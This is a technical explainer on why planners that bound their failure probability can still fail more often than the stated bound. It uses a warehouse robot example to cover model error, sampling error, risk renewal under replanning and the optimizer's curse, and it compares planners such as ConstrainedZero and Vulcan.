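# Why a planner that bounds its failure probability can still fail too often: modelled and true failure rates

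## What a planner's failure bound says

A planner is a program that chooses actions by comparing their predicted consequences. The predictions come from a model of the world, which may be a set of hand-written rules or a neural network trained on recorded experience. The planner takes a candidate sequence of actions and runs the model forward from the present situation. Each simulated run, called a rollout, produces one possible future. After many rollouts of many candidates, the planner carries out the plan with the best score. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the safety of learned models, points out that the search determines which parts of the model matter most, because the planner depends on the model's accuracy in whatever situations the search reaches.

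When a failure could hurt someone or break something, designers often make the planner reject every plan whose probability of failure exceeds a set limit. The plan it returns then has a stated failure probability of, say, less than 1%. The system may still fail several times as often, depending on what the 1% refers to.

In this example, a robot carries parcels across a warehouse floor. The failure event is contact with a shelf, wall, vehicle or person at any moment of a delivery. The horizon, the number of steps over which the planner evaluates a plan, is 60, enough for a whole delivery. The model uses a simple pattern from *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026). The map divides the floor into cells, and each command moves the robot one cell. With a small probability ε, the robot instead slips sideways, left or right with equal probability. If it slips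 into an obstacle, it enters a crash state and stays there.

### The chance constraint

A chance constraint is a requirement that the probability of failure stay at or below a target bound, usually written Δ. For the robot it reads:

P(the robot hits something at any step of the delivery) ≤ Δ, with Δ = 1%.

*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) traces the first optimization problem of this form to 1958. In planning, the designer lists the combinations of state and action that count as failures, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest reward among those that satisfy the constraint. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for a planner based on Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation.

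The older alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each failure and let the planner weigh reward against failures. But nobody knows in advance which penalty will produce a 1% failure rate. Moss and colleagues tested penalties from 10 to 1,000 points in a comparison planner of this kind to see what failure rate each one gave. With a chance constraint, the designer specifies the rate directly, and safety requirements in fields such as aviation often take that form already.

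The probability in the constraint depends on a distribution, though. Most of the theory that Geng and Xie review assumes that one fixed distribution, known or unknown, governs the uncertain quantities. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) also assumes that the planner is given the true distribution of the disturbances, whereas a warehouse planner has only the one in its model.

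### Three failure numbers

Three different numbers can all pass for "the failure probability" of a plan.

The *estimated failure probability* is the number the search computes and compares with Δ. The *model failure probability* is the exact probability of failure if the model were perfectly accurate. The *true failure rate* is the long-run share of real executions that fail.

The planner's estimate differs from the model's exact failure probability because the exact value is rarely available. Geng and Xie note that computing such a probability requires evaluating a high-dimensional integral, which is generally intractable, and that simulation may be the only general method. The planner therefore samples or uses a learned approximation.

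Suppose the slip probability ε is 0.6% in the robot's model, and the planner is considering a route that passes five cells with a shelf directly on one side. Anywhere else, the robot can recover from a slip by steering back. In each of the five cells, the chance of slipping toward the shelf is 0.3%, so the model failure probability is 1 − 0.997⁵, or about 1.5%, which is above the 1% target. The planner estimates this probability from 500 rollouts. It gets 4 collisions, where the average would be 7.5, so its estimate is 0.8% and it accepts the route. But someone has polished the warehouse floor, and the real robot slips on 1.6% of its moves. The true failure probability for the route is therefore 1 − 0.992⁵, or about 4%.

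| Quantity | Value for this route | Collisions expected in 1,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Target bound | 1% | at most 10 |
| Estimated failure probability | 0.8% | 8 |
| Model failure probability | 1.5% | 15 |
| True failure rate | 4% | 40 |

An operator who trusts the estimate expects 8 collisions in 1,000 deliveries and gets about 40. The gap of 3.2 percentage points splits into two parts:

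true rate − estimate = (model failure probability − estimate) + (true rate − model failure probability)

3.2 points = 0.7 points of estimation + 2.5 points of model error.

The split is useful because the two parts need different remedies. More rollouts shrink the estimation part. With 50,000 rollouts, the estimate would be close to 1.5%, and the planner would reject the route. It might then choose a longer one that passes only three shelf-side cells and has a model failure probability of 0.9%. That route meets the target in the model, but on the polished floor it fails 2.4% of the time, still more than twice the target. Further simulation would not reveal this.

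Wrong parameters are a milder problem than missing events, because the model still includes slipping. If the model doesn't include people stepping out from behind shelves, collisions with them have probability zero in every rollout. Wang and colleagues also point out that a planner that reports no violations in its model may still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event.

Either part can also be negative. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how prediction errors can make a learned safety estimate too cautious in some places and overconfident in others, and treats overconfidence as the more dangerous error. A pessimistic model can therefore make a poor estimate look accurate. If the real robot slipped less than the model assumes, the true rate might be 0.8% and match the estimate until the floor changed, because two errors of 0.7 points in opposite directions would cancel out.

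Tests in simulation often check only the estimation part. With a target failure rate of 0.01, Moss and colleagues measured a rate of 0.01 ± 0.01 (standard error) over 100 episodes of a benchmark in which an agent must work out its position before stopping. The planner searched with the same simulator that generated the test episodes, so the model part was zero. The result is decent evidence about the search, within the wide margin of error that 100 episodes allow, but it doesn't show how often the planner would fail if the simulator were wrong.

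In real use, the planner picks a new plan for each delivery, and each of the three numbers becomes an average over the plans it picked.

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses "model error" in a different sense. It splits the real failure rate itself, rather than the gap between that rate and an estimate. Model error is the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach with the same model, cost function and computing budget, and search error is whatever the tested planner adds to that. Changing only how the search proposes actions cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes of simulated pushing and navigation tasks, so the search was responsible for at least 55% of the original failures. Those planners had no failure bound, and a failure meant missing the goal. Under the paper's definitions, a plan that looks good only because the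 model overrates it counts as search error if another planner could have avoided it. In the split for the delivery robot, the same overrating counts as model error, because the model's exact number for that plan is wrong.

### What a true bound permits

Even if every part of the gap were zero and the robot hit something in 1% of deliveries, the chance of at least one collision in the first 100 deliveries would be 63%. So a single collision, even on the first day, does not refute a 1% bound, and a first week without collisions is only weak evidence for it. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 4% one requires counting failures over many runs.

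Bounds in real missions can be far looser than 1%. Ono and colleagues report that ground operators for the Mars Exploration Rovers decided whether to correct a spacecraft's trajectory before entry by checking whether its probability of landing safely met a threshold of 91% for Spirit or 96% for Opportunity. Spirit could therefore meet its threshold with a 9% chance of being lost, and Opportunity with a 4% chance.

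### What the probability ranges over

A bound such as "fails with probability at most 1%" needs to specify whether the 1% applies to each time step or to the whole run. Some planners bound the risk at each step. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) mentions a well-known example, CC-RRT. If the robot had an independent 1% chance of collision at each of 60 steps, it would hit something in about 45% of deliveries. A bound on the whole run is called a joint chance constraint, and it is what most people take the number to mean. One safe way to get a joint bound of Δ is to make the per-step limits add up to Δ. For Δ = 1% and 60 equal steps, each limit is about 0.017%. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

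The planning horizon can cause the same confusion less visibly. A planner that plans only 10 steps at a time, replanning at the end of each window, may keep the failure probability of every window below 1%. But a 60-step delivery contains six windows, so its total risk can be nearly 6%.

A failure bound may hold on average across tasks without holding for each one. Natraj and colleagues prove a bound for a robot whose true dynamics are unknown, and they stress that it is "not a per-task guarantee". The probability is taken over a population of planning problems with different obstacles, starting points and goals. Suppose nine out of ten deliveries use wide aisles and fail 0.1% of the time, while the tenth crosses a busy loading bay and fails 9.1% of the time. The average failure rate is 1%, so a 1% bound over the population holds, even though deliveries across the loading bay fail at about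 nine times that rate.

Some guarantees include another probability, that the guarantee itself is correct. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this probability separately from its safety limit. With high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy that the method selects meets the limit. If a vendor claims with 95% confidence that the robot fails in at most 1% of deliveries, the 5% is the chance that unlucky training or testing produced a false claim, not a share of deliveries.

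### Failure probability and expected cost

Much of the research on safe learning limits expected cumulative cost rather than the probability of failure. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this limit among the most popular formulations. The designer assigns a cost to each unsafe step, adds up the costs in each run, and requires the average total across runs to stay below a threshold.

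Average cost is a poor measure of how often things go wrong. Suppose a scratched shelf has a cost of 1, a toppled shelf has a cost of 100, and the expected cost per delivery must not exceed 0.05. A robot that scratches a shelf in 5% of deliveries meets this limit exactly, and so does one that topples a shelf in 0.05% of deliveries. Only the second robot satisfies a chance constraint that limits the probability of any contact to 1% per delivery.

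Which verdict is better depends on what the designer cares about. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) prefer chance constraints because a limit on the average may fail to control rare runs with very high cost. Their constraint requires the total cost of a run to stay under a budget with high probability, so the designer can set a budget that the toppled shelf exceeds and the scratch does not. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) objects that a chance constraint needs a yes-or-no definition of danger and so ignores differences in severity among the outcomes that count as dangerous. Both points are right, and a designer who cares about severity as well as frequency probably needs more than one constraint.

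Expected-cost limits are popular partly because they are easier to compute. Costs add up step by step, so standard planning methods can handle them, but the probability of at least one collision in a run can't be split into a sum over steps in the same way. Ono and colleagues get around this by counting the number of unsafe steps in a run, N. The probability that N is at least 1 never exceeds the average of N, so a planner that keeps this average at or below Δ also satisfies the chance constraint.

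A robot can meet a limit on failure probability even when its average N exceeds that limit. If it gets wedged against a shelf for 10 steps in 0.5% of its runs, only 0.5% of its runs fail, but its average N is 0.05, five times a 1% limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on the same idea and states that the cost limit is sufficient for the probability limit but not equivalent to it. An expected-cost limit supports a claim about failure probability only if the cost counts failures. If the cost measures something else, a limit of 0.05 does not show that at most 5% of runs fail.

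### Acting without seeing everything

So far, the robot has known exactly where it and every obstacle are. Real robots have cameras with blind spots and maps that go out of date, so they can't observe the full state of the world, which is called partial observability. The standard response is to plan with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate this with four cells in a row, of which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. Moves go the wrong way one time in ten. The agent starts with equal belief in the three ordinary cells. After one move east without seeing the goal, its belief is 10%, 45% and 45% for the first, second and fourth cells. After a second such move, it is 10%, 16% and 74%.

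Chance constraints also apply in this setting. RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) is an early search method for it that discards branches that are too risky. The probability that an action fails immediately is the total probability that the planner's belief assigns to states where that action counts as a failure. The risk of the whole plan is calculated from these probabilities.

The belief also depends on the model, because updating it requires knowing how often the sensors are wrong. Suppose there is a trolley in a certain aisle 10% of the time, and the robot's camera reports the aisle clear. If the model assumes that the camera misses 2% of trolleys and never reports one that is not there, the believed probability of a trolley falls to 0.2%. This is well below the robot's 1% bound, so it drives on. If the camera actually misses 20% of trolleys, there is a trolley in the aisle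 2.2% of the times that it reports clear. This error belongs to the model part of the gap and is present before the first rollout begins.

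## Finding out how the planner computes and enforces its bound

To reject a risky plan, a planner needs an estimate of the risk and a rule for using it. Either can be flawed even when the model is perfect. ConstrainedZero (Moss et al., 2024) is a useful example because its paper describes every step and tests versions with parts removed. Later planners handle several of the steps differently.

ConstrainedZero trains a neural network on simulated runs before deployment. Once deployed, it builds a search tree before every action and uses the network to assess the situations at the tree's edge. This two-stage design comes from AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

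### How a plan gets its failure estimate

The network takes a summary of the planner's belief and has three output branches, called heads, which return an expected reward, a weighting of the available actions and a failure probability. To produce training data for the failure head, the planner completes a run in the simulator and labels each step by whether a failure happened at that step or later. If a run crashes at step 40, all 40 steps are labelled as failures. The head therefore learns the probability of failing during the rest of the run if the planner keeps acting as it did in the training runs.

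The summary loses information. In the simplest of the three test problems, the head receives only the mean and standard deviation of the agent's possible positions. Suppose the delivery robot's head had only those two numbers for a trolley in the aisle. A trolley that is equally likely to be one metre left or one metre right of the centre line has the same mean and standard deviation as one whose position follows a bell curve around the centre line with a standard deviation of one metre. Driving down the middle may be safe in the first case and dangerous in the second, where the trolley is probably near the middle, but the head has to return the same estimate for both. More simulation does not remove this kind of error, because every simulation that ends at the head inherits it. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space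 Planning*, also object that the head learns offline from simulated data, so the error caused by differences between simulated and real data is unknown.

Each simulation in the search starts at the current belief and works down the tree. The search chooses an action, draws a possible next belief from the simulator and records p, the probability that the action fails immediately. When it reaches a belief that is not yet in the tree, or its depth limit, it takes the failure head's estimate p′ for everything that follows. On the way back up, it combines the immediate and future risks at each level:

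p + δ(1 − p)p′

With δ = 1, this is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. If p is 0.3% and p′ is 0.6%, the result is 0.898%, just under their sum of 0.9%.

Failures at different steps are often not independent. Suppose a hidden trolley causes a collision now with probability 1% and another later with probability 1%, and either both happen or neither does. The true risk of at least one collision is 1%, but the formula, which assumes independence, gives 1.99%. The formula overestimates the risk in this case. It can also underestimate the risk, but at one level by at most p times p′, which is 0.01 percentage points when both are 1%.

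The discount δ can do more harm. Moss and colleagues include it to control how much future failures count, and they note that a value below 1 amounts to assuming that the run may end at each step. The discount applies at every level of the tree, so with δ = 0.95 and ten levels, a 1.6% risk reported by the head shrinks to 0.96% at the top, and the plan passes a 1% limit. Anyone who checks such a planner should find out what δ was.

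F, the number that the planner finally compares with its limit, is a running average over all the simulations that passed through an action, including those with later choices that the search tried and would not make again. Suppose that after entering an aisle the robot can wait for a person to pass, with a 0.5% risk, or squeeze by, with a 4% risk. If 80 simulations wait and 20 squeeze by, F for entering the aisle is 1.2%. The planner rejects the aisle, although the risk would be only 0.5% if the robot always waited.

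Other planners handle this step differently. Carpin's *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) describes a planner for a robot that collects rewards at various sites and must reach its destination before its time runs out. The search stores the failure estimate of the best acceptable continuation it has found, which would be 0.5% in the example, but picking the best of several noisy estimates introduces its own bias. Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner keeps an average but subtracts the contributions of actions the search has since ruled out as unsafe.

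### Which actions pass the limit

During the search, the planner scores each action by taking its estimated reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and adding a bonus if the policy head favours the action and the search has rarely tried it. If F is above the threshold, the planner sets the score to 0. It applies the same threshold when it makes its final choice at the top of the tree.

This rule can fail to select the safest action when every action's estimated risk is above the threshold. Suppose the robot is boxed in, its three possible actions have estimated risks of 4%, 7% and 12%, and the threshold is fixed at 1%. All three scores become zero, so the choice depends on how the program breaks ties, and the program could pick the 12% action.

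ConstrainedZero avoids this by letting the threshold move. Every belief in the tree has its own threshold, which starts at the target Δ. Each time the search updates an action's F, it compares F with the threshold Δ(b) for that belief and makes one of two changes:

- if F is above Δ(b), the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ);
- if F is at or below Δ(b), the threshold falls by ηΔ.

Here η is a step size. The planner then clips the result to lie between the lowest and highest F among the actions at that belief, which guarantees that at least one action passes. It selects an action using the larger of the clipped threshold and the original target. The threshold in use is therefore never below the target and can be far above it.

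For the boxed-in robot, clipping raises the threshold from 1% to at least 4% in a single update. The safest action then passes, and the robot takes a 4% risk. This is better than a tie-break, but anyone who reads "limit: 1%" in the configuration file would not expect it.

The gradual part of the update is very slow by comparison. Moss and colleagues used η = 0.00001 for their final results. With a 1% target, each rise is just under 0.001 percentage points, so moving a threshold from 1% to 2% takes about 1,000 rises at the same belief. Where no action meets the target, clipping probably causes nearly all of the change in the threshold. When they tried larger steps on one test problem, the threshold rose faster, and the planner earned more reward and took more risk.

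### What the convergence result covers

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, originally designed the update for forecasting. A forecaster predicts a range for the next value of some quantity, such as the volatility of a share price, and then observes the actual value. The method widens later ranges after a miss and narrows them slightly after a hit. They prove that the long-run share of misses approaches the target whatever process generates the data. For a 10% target and their step size of 0.005, the share of misses after 10,000 forecasts must be within 1.8 percentage points of the target.

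*Chance-Constrained POMDP Planning with Learned Neural Network Surrogates*, a shorter account of ConstrainedZero by Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, cites this work as proof that the threshold "converges exactly to the desired target over time". But the theorem is about the share of misses and does not establish where the threshold settles.

More importantly, a miss in the forecasting problem is a real outcome outside the predicted range, whereas a miss in ConstrainedZero is a search estimate that exceeds the threshold. The update uses no crashes, real or simulated. If the robot crashed in half its runs while every estimate stayed at 0.5%, the update would never record a miss.

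With a 1% target, each rise in the threshold is 99 times as large as each fall, so without clipping the threshold stops drifting when about one estimate in 100 lies above it. If most estimates are near 20%, that balance point is near or above 20%. The 1% is then the share of estimates that exceed the threshold, although the designer meant it to be the share of runs that fail.

Even this weaker property does not fully hold for ConstrainedZero. With its step size, the formula bounds the gap at about 99,000 divided by the number of updates, so a single belief would need roughly 100,000 updates before the bound excluded any possible gap. Clipping also invalidates the proof. If a belief has only one action and its F stays at 30%, clipping holds the threshold at 30%, so no estimate exceeds it and the share of misses is 0% instead of 1%.

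Moss and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that adapting the threshold while planning with approximations may cause deviations from the target despite the convergence guarantee, and that a fixed threshold does not guarantee the desired safety either. They support adaptation mainly with experiments.

### What happened without the adaptive threshold

Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated problems. In LightDark, an agent on a line fails unless it stops within one unit of the origin, but it sees its position clearly only near a light some distance away. In the collision-avoidance problem, an aircraft climbs or descends to keep clear of another. In the carbon-storage problem, the agent decides where to drill and how fast to inject carbon dioxide underground, and any leak is a failure. The researchers ran each version of the planner 100 times on each problem. The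 table gives the share of runs that failed.

| Version | LightDark (target 1%) | Collision avoidance (target 1%) | Carbon storage (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Fixed limit, no adaptation | 66% | 3% | 69% |
| Search without the network | 1% | 32% | 100% |
| Policy head alone, no search | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Failure head alone, looking one step ahead | 80% | 0% | 0% |

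With a hard limit of 1% on its failure probability, the planner failed in two thirds of its runs on LightDark. On LightDark and carbon storage, the gap between the observed failure rate and the limit is far too large to be due to chance. The collision avoidance result is much weaker evidence, since 3 failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate close to 1%.

The paper describes only one simulator, used for both planning and testing, so model error cannot explain the difference between 1% and 66%. The whole difference therefore comes from how this version learned, estimated risks and selected actions.

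Moss and colleagues say that a planner with a fixed limit does not take the outcomes of its actions into account, while the adaptive one adjusts its constraint in response to feedback from the environment. This doesn't fit the update rule very well, because the rule uses only the search's estimates. Outcomes do affect the planner through the training of its failure head, but the fixed-limit version trains its head in the same way.

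The design allows two other explanations. The estimates may have been far too low, so that dangerous actions fell under the limit. Or it may be that often no action passed, so all the scores were zero and the tie-break decided. Ties would be especially common early in training, when an untrained failure head typically returns values near 50% for every action. The planner would then collect its training runs almost without guidance, and the network would learn from those runs. The fixed-limit version had no adaptation during training either, so the comparison doesn't show whether the damage happened in training or in use. Running the fully trained network with a fixed limit would help to show which.

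The rewards on LightDark also suggest that the fixed-limit planner behaved almost as if it had no limit. Its average return was 27.5, while the full planner's was 13.1. A version that looked one step ahead and considered only expected reward averaged 28.0 and failed in 72% of its runs. The fixed-limit planner probably stopped early and guessed, because later rewards count for less.

On LightDark, an agent that looked one step ahead and used only the failure head failed in 80% of its runs. A likely reason is that the head's estimates assume the full planner will make all the later decisions, whereas this agent made them by a different rule. The policy head, by contrast, did nearly as well alone as the full planner on all three problems. The trained policy already provided most of the safety, so the full planner's low failure rates are weak evidence that its failure estimates were accurate.

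### Limiting every history, or testing a finished plan

Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, found a way to enforce a bound without estimating the failure probability of a whole policy. Their planner also uses Monte Carlo tree search, but it places a limit on each history, meaning each sequence of states and actions that could occur. It needs a model that gives the probability r of failing at each step. For every history without a failure, it calculates

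(1 − S) / S,

where S is the product of (1 − r) over all the steps. If the figure exceeds the limit, Vulcan deletes the last action and searches on as though it had never existed.

The delivery robot's shorter route goes past five shelf-side cells, each with a 0.3% chance of a collision. S is 0.997⁵, or 98.5%, and the figure that Vulcan compares with the limit is 1.51%, so it rejects the route under a 1% limit. The longer route goes past three such cells and has a figure of 0.91%, so Vulcan accepts it.

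The method works because the average of this figure over everything that could happen, with failed runs counted as zero, equals the policy's failure probability. On the five-cell route, 98.5% of runs survive and have a figure of 1.51%, so the average over all runs is 1.49%, the model failure probability. If no history has a figure above 1%, the average can't exceed 1% either. Vulcan can therefore check each history without information about the rest of the policy.

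The condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose one delivery in ten meets a blocked aisle and must take a detour with a 5% risk, while the other nine carry no risk. The overall failure probability is 0.5%, well inside the limit, but the detour's history has a figure of 5.3% and Vulcan rejects it. The loss was modest in tests. On a gambling problem with ten moves, Vulcan took 310 seconds to find complete policies that earned 1.2% less than the best possible one, which RAO* took 3,516 seconds to find.

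Vulcan's guarantee holds inside the model, for a fixed horizon, when the agent can see the full state. If the search stops early, the policy is incomplete and the guarantee covers only the states explored so far, as if the run ended there. Ayton and Williams found that short searches on the gambling problem typically returned incomplete policies. If a planner must return a policy within a fraction of a second, its guarantee may therefore cover only the first part of each run.

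The planner in *LaPlaSS* (Reeves and Williams, 2024) uses a scheme called "generate-and-test". It first generates a path with a fast, simplified model that has no randomness. To test the path, it simulates it about 10,000 times with a more accurate learned model and fits a bell curve to the simulated positions at each time step. It uses these curves to calculate the chance of hitting each obstacle. If the total is above the limit, it adds a constraint that pushes the path away from its riskiest point and generates a new one.

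The simplified model can be crude because its errors lead to a rejected plan or a worse route but don't affect the risk estimate. A search that uses the same numbers to find plans and to judge them lacks this advantage. In 100 trials on a problem with known equations of motion and a 10% risk limit, the method took about 11 seconds per plan, and the plans had an average estimated risk of 3.2%. An existing method took over 120 seconds per plan, and its plans had an average estimated risk of 2.3%.

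The check is less independent than it looks when the planner learns both models, because the simplified model works inside the internal representation that the accurate one learned, and both depend on the same recordings. A gap in the recordings therefore affects both the proposed plan and its test. Reeves and Williams assume that the data adequately cover the conditions in which the robot will operate. They also assume that collision risks at different times are independent, which usually overstates the total risk when one bad drift causes trouble at several steps. The bell curves are a greater worry, because they can smooth away a small cluster of simulated paths that run into an obstacle. A builder could count the collisions among the 10,000 simulations directly and compare the resulting rate with the planner's estimate. In their drone example, Reeves and Williams use more than ten hours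 of recorded flight and produce a planned path, but they report no flight along it.

### How replanning renews the risk allowance

Most planners carry out only the first action of a plan and then plan again. Replanning lets them use new information, but it can also reset their risk allowance each time.

Suppose the delivery robot passes 20 junctions, each with a narrow shortcut that carries a 1% risk of collision. At the first junction, the planner considers taking the shortcut and then using wide, safe aisles for the rest of the delivery. This plan has a 1% probability of failure, which is within the limit, so the planner accepts it. If the robot reaches the next junction safely, the planner accepts the same kind of plan again, because it no longer counts the risk from the first shortcut. If this happens at all 20 junctions, the probability of a collision during the delivery is 1 − 0.99²⁰,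 or about 18%. Each plan met the limit and its risk was estimated correctly, but at each new junction the planner replaced the safe remainder of the old plan with a plan that took another shortcut.

Shrinking the allowance in proportion to the planning window does not solve the problem. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, show that a planner can use a window's whole allowance on the first step, then receive a new allowance when it replans. For a 60-step delivery with a 1% target and a 10-step window, the proportional allowance is 0.17% per window. A robot that replans at every step can take a 0.17% risk sixty times, for a total of 10%. In the worst case, the total is the target multiplied by the number of steps in the window.

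In their remedy, the planner starts with a risk budget and subtracts the risk of each action it takes. That risk includes both the chance of a collision at the next step and the chance of a collision during an emergency stop begun from there. Every new plan must fit within the remaining budget, and if none does, the vehicle stops at once. A designer who wants to limit the rate of accidents over a long period, instead of the total for one task, can add a small amount to the budget at every step. In the shortcut example, a robot with a 1% budget could take one shortcut and would then have to use the wide aisles for the rest of the delivery.

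Huang and colleagues tested the method in two simulated driving scenarios and demonstrated it on an autonomous heavy truck. They assume that someone has already validated the models of the vehicle and the surrounding traffic. The total risk is only as reliable as the individual risk estimates added to get it, which come from the model.

ConstrainedZero instead trains its failure head on complete runs in which the planner replanned at every step, so the head's estimate should include the risks of later decisions. If the robot habitually took all 20 shortcuts, the estimated future risk at the first junction would be about 17% rather than 1%. This protection weakens if δ is below 1 or if the adaptive threshold rises enough to allow the plan. Vulcan avoids the problem by computing one policy for the whole horizon, as long as the robot follows that policy. The problem returns if an operator reruns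 Vulcan with the full limit after every move.

### Questions to ask of any planner

**Which event does the probability describe?** A planner's definition of failure can exclude events that an operator would count as failures. The budget method of Huang and colleagues counts a stationary vehicle as safe even if something hits it. A planner may also limit several failures separately. *Fast Stochastic Post-Fault Replanning for Launch Vehicles under Persistent Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) replans a rocket's ascent after a fault and sets a limit on the probability of violating each constraint. It enforces each limit with a safety margin, which is about 2.3 standard deviations of the predicted variation for a 1% limit. If a rocket had five constraints at 1% each, the chance of violating at least one could be as high as 5%. A recent planner might not limit a failure probability at all. *Risk-Averse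 Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* averages the worst share of possible costs at the current step, which makes the planner more careful about its present position but doesn't give a failure rate for the run.

**Which horizon does it cover?** The name of the constraint may not settle this, because researchers use "joint chance constraint" both for all the constraints at a single step and for all the constraints over a whole mission, as *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) points out. Per-step limits that add up to a mission-wide bound become extremely strict on long missions. With 1,000 equal steps, a 1% bound leaves 0.001% for each. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) explains that such limits are overly cautious because they ignore the link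 between violations at different times, as when the robot stays wedged against a shelf. A vendor who finds these limits unworkable has a reason to loosen them, so it is worth asking whether the vendor then recalculated the mission-wide claim.

**Which policy does the estimate assume for later decisions?** A failure probability depends on what the system will do next. Zhitnikov and Indelman criticize several planners for enforcing their constraint only at the top of the search tree. Such a planner may include the reward from squeezing past a person later in the run, even though its safety check will forbid that move when the time comes. Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner removes unsafe actions throughout the tree, so the later actions it evaluates are closer to the ones it will allow. Its safety assurance holds for the tree built so far, whenever the search stops.

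**What happens when no plan qualifies?** The answers differ more than the similar-looking limits suggest.

| Planner | Later behaviour assumed in the estimate | Response when no plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero, fixed limit | The search's own choices, then the planner's behaviour in training | Scores every action zero, so a tie-break decides |
| ConstrainedZero, adaptive limit | The same | Raises the limit until at least one action passes |
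| Vulcan | The policy it returns, up to the horizon | Returns "no solution" |
| LaPlaSS | The proposed sequence of commands, without replanning | Declares the problem infeasible |
| Carpin | The best acceptable route found so far | Heads for the destination |
| Huang and colleagues | The current plan, with an emergency stop available after the next step | Stops the vehicle, or keeps it stopped |

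When the planner returns "no solution", a moving robot still has to do something, and heading straight for the destination may carry more risk than the limit allows. A builder should therefore log every decision at which no plan passed, along with the action taken and its estimated risk. If the robot makes 20 decisions per delivery and each has an independent one-in-50 chance of having no qualifying plan, 33% of deliveries will include at least one such decision. The failure rate then depends heavily on the rule for choosing an action in these cases, which is not part of the stated bound.

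## Checking for sampling error and for the effect of picking the best plan

A plan can pass the limit by luck, even if the model is perfect. Assume for now that the robot's model matches the warehouse exactly. The robot's first route had a 1.5% chance of a collision, but the planner accepted it under a 1% limit because only 4 of 500 rollouts had collisions. A route with this risk has 5 or fewer collisions in 500 rollouts, and so passes, 24% of the time.

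If a plan has a model failure probability of p, the share of failures in N independent rollouts is right on average, with a typical error (the standard error) of √(p(1 − p)/N). For a 3% plan and 100 rollouts, this error is 1.7 percentage points, which is more than the limit itself. The planner accepts the plan if it sees at most one failure, and the probability of that is

0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 19.5%.

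A planner seldom tests only one plan, though. If it tests 20 different plans that each fail 3% of the time, using 100 rollouts per plan, the chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.805²⁰, or about 99%. The planner then selects a plan that passed.

Suppose that the robot takes a slow route with a known risk of 0.5% whenever no fast plan passes, and that every fast plan has a true risk of 3%.

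| Fast plans compared | Chance that the robot takes one | Resulting failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 66% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 99% | 3.0% |

The test is the same in every row. A designer who gives the planner more computing time to consider more plans makes this robot less safe.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They considered a decision maker who estimates the value of several alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen alternative turns out worse than its estimate on average, because the choice favours estimates that are too high.

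Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that also works for a planner that picks the plan with the lowest estimated failure probability. Let c be the chosen plan, s the truly safest plan, p a true failure probability, and p̂ its estimate.

- p̂(c) ≤ p̂(s), because the planner chose c.
- p(c) ≥ p(s), because s is the safest.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives p̂(c) − p(c) ≤ p̂(s) − p(s). The right-hand side averages zero because s doesn't depend on the rollouts. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or less, so the chosen plan's true failure probability is, on average, at least as high as its estimate. With the 20 plans above, the lowest estimate averages about 0.4%, while the true probability is 3%.

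The bias grows with the number of plans, though more and more slowly, because the most favourable error tends to be larger when there are more estimates. When all the alternatives are equally good and their errors follow a bell curve, Smith and Winkler calculate an average disappointment of 0.56 standard errors for two alternatives, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. For 30 it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

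The disappointment also grows with the noise because it is a multiple of the standard error, so quadrupling the rollouts halves it. With 1,000 rollouts instead of 100, a plan with a 3% failure rate passes a 1% limit only about once in 55,000 tests. But a plan with a 1.5% failure rate still passes 12% of the time, and among 20 such plans, at least one passes 92% of the time. More rollouts make the likely overshoot smaller, but some plans just over the limit will still pass.

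The effect of picking the best plan is largest when the alternatives are equally good. If one plan is far safer than the rest, luck rarely changes the choice. But differences between the plans reduce the effect less than the original paper suggested. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an error in the original simulation. For three alternatives spaced one standard error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22 as first printed.

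Smith and Winkler also expect the effect to shrink when the estimates tend to err in the same direction. A planner can arrange this by testing every plan against the same sampled slips, which also makes the comparison between plans fairer. But if the sample happens to contain few slips, all the estimates will be too low, and several unsafe plans may pass.

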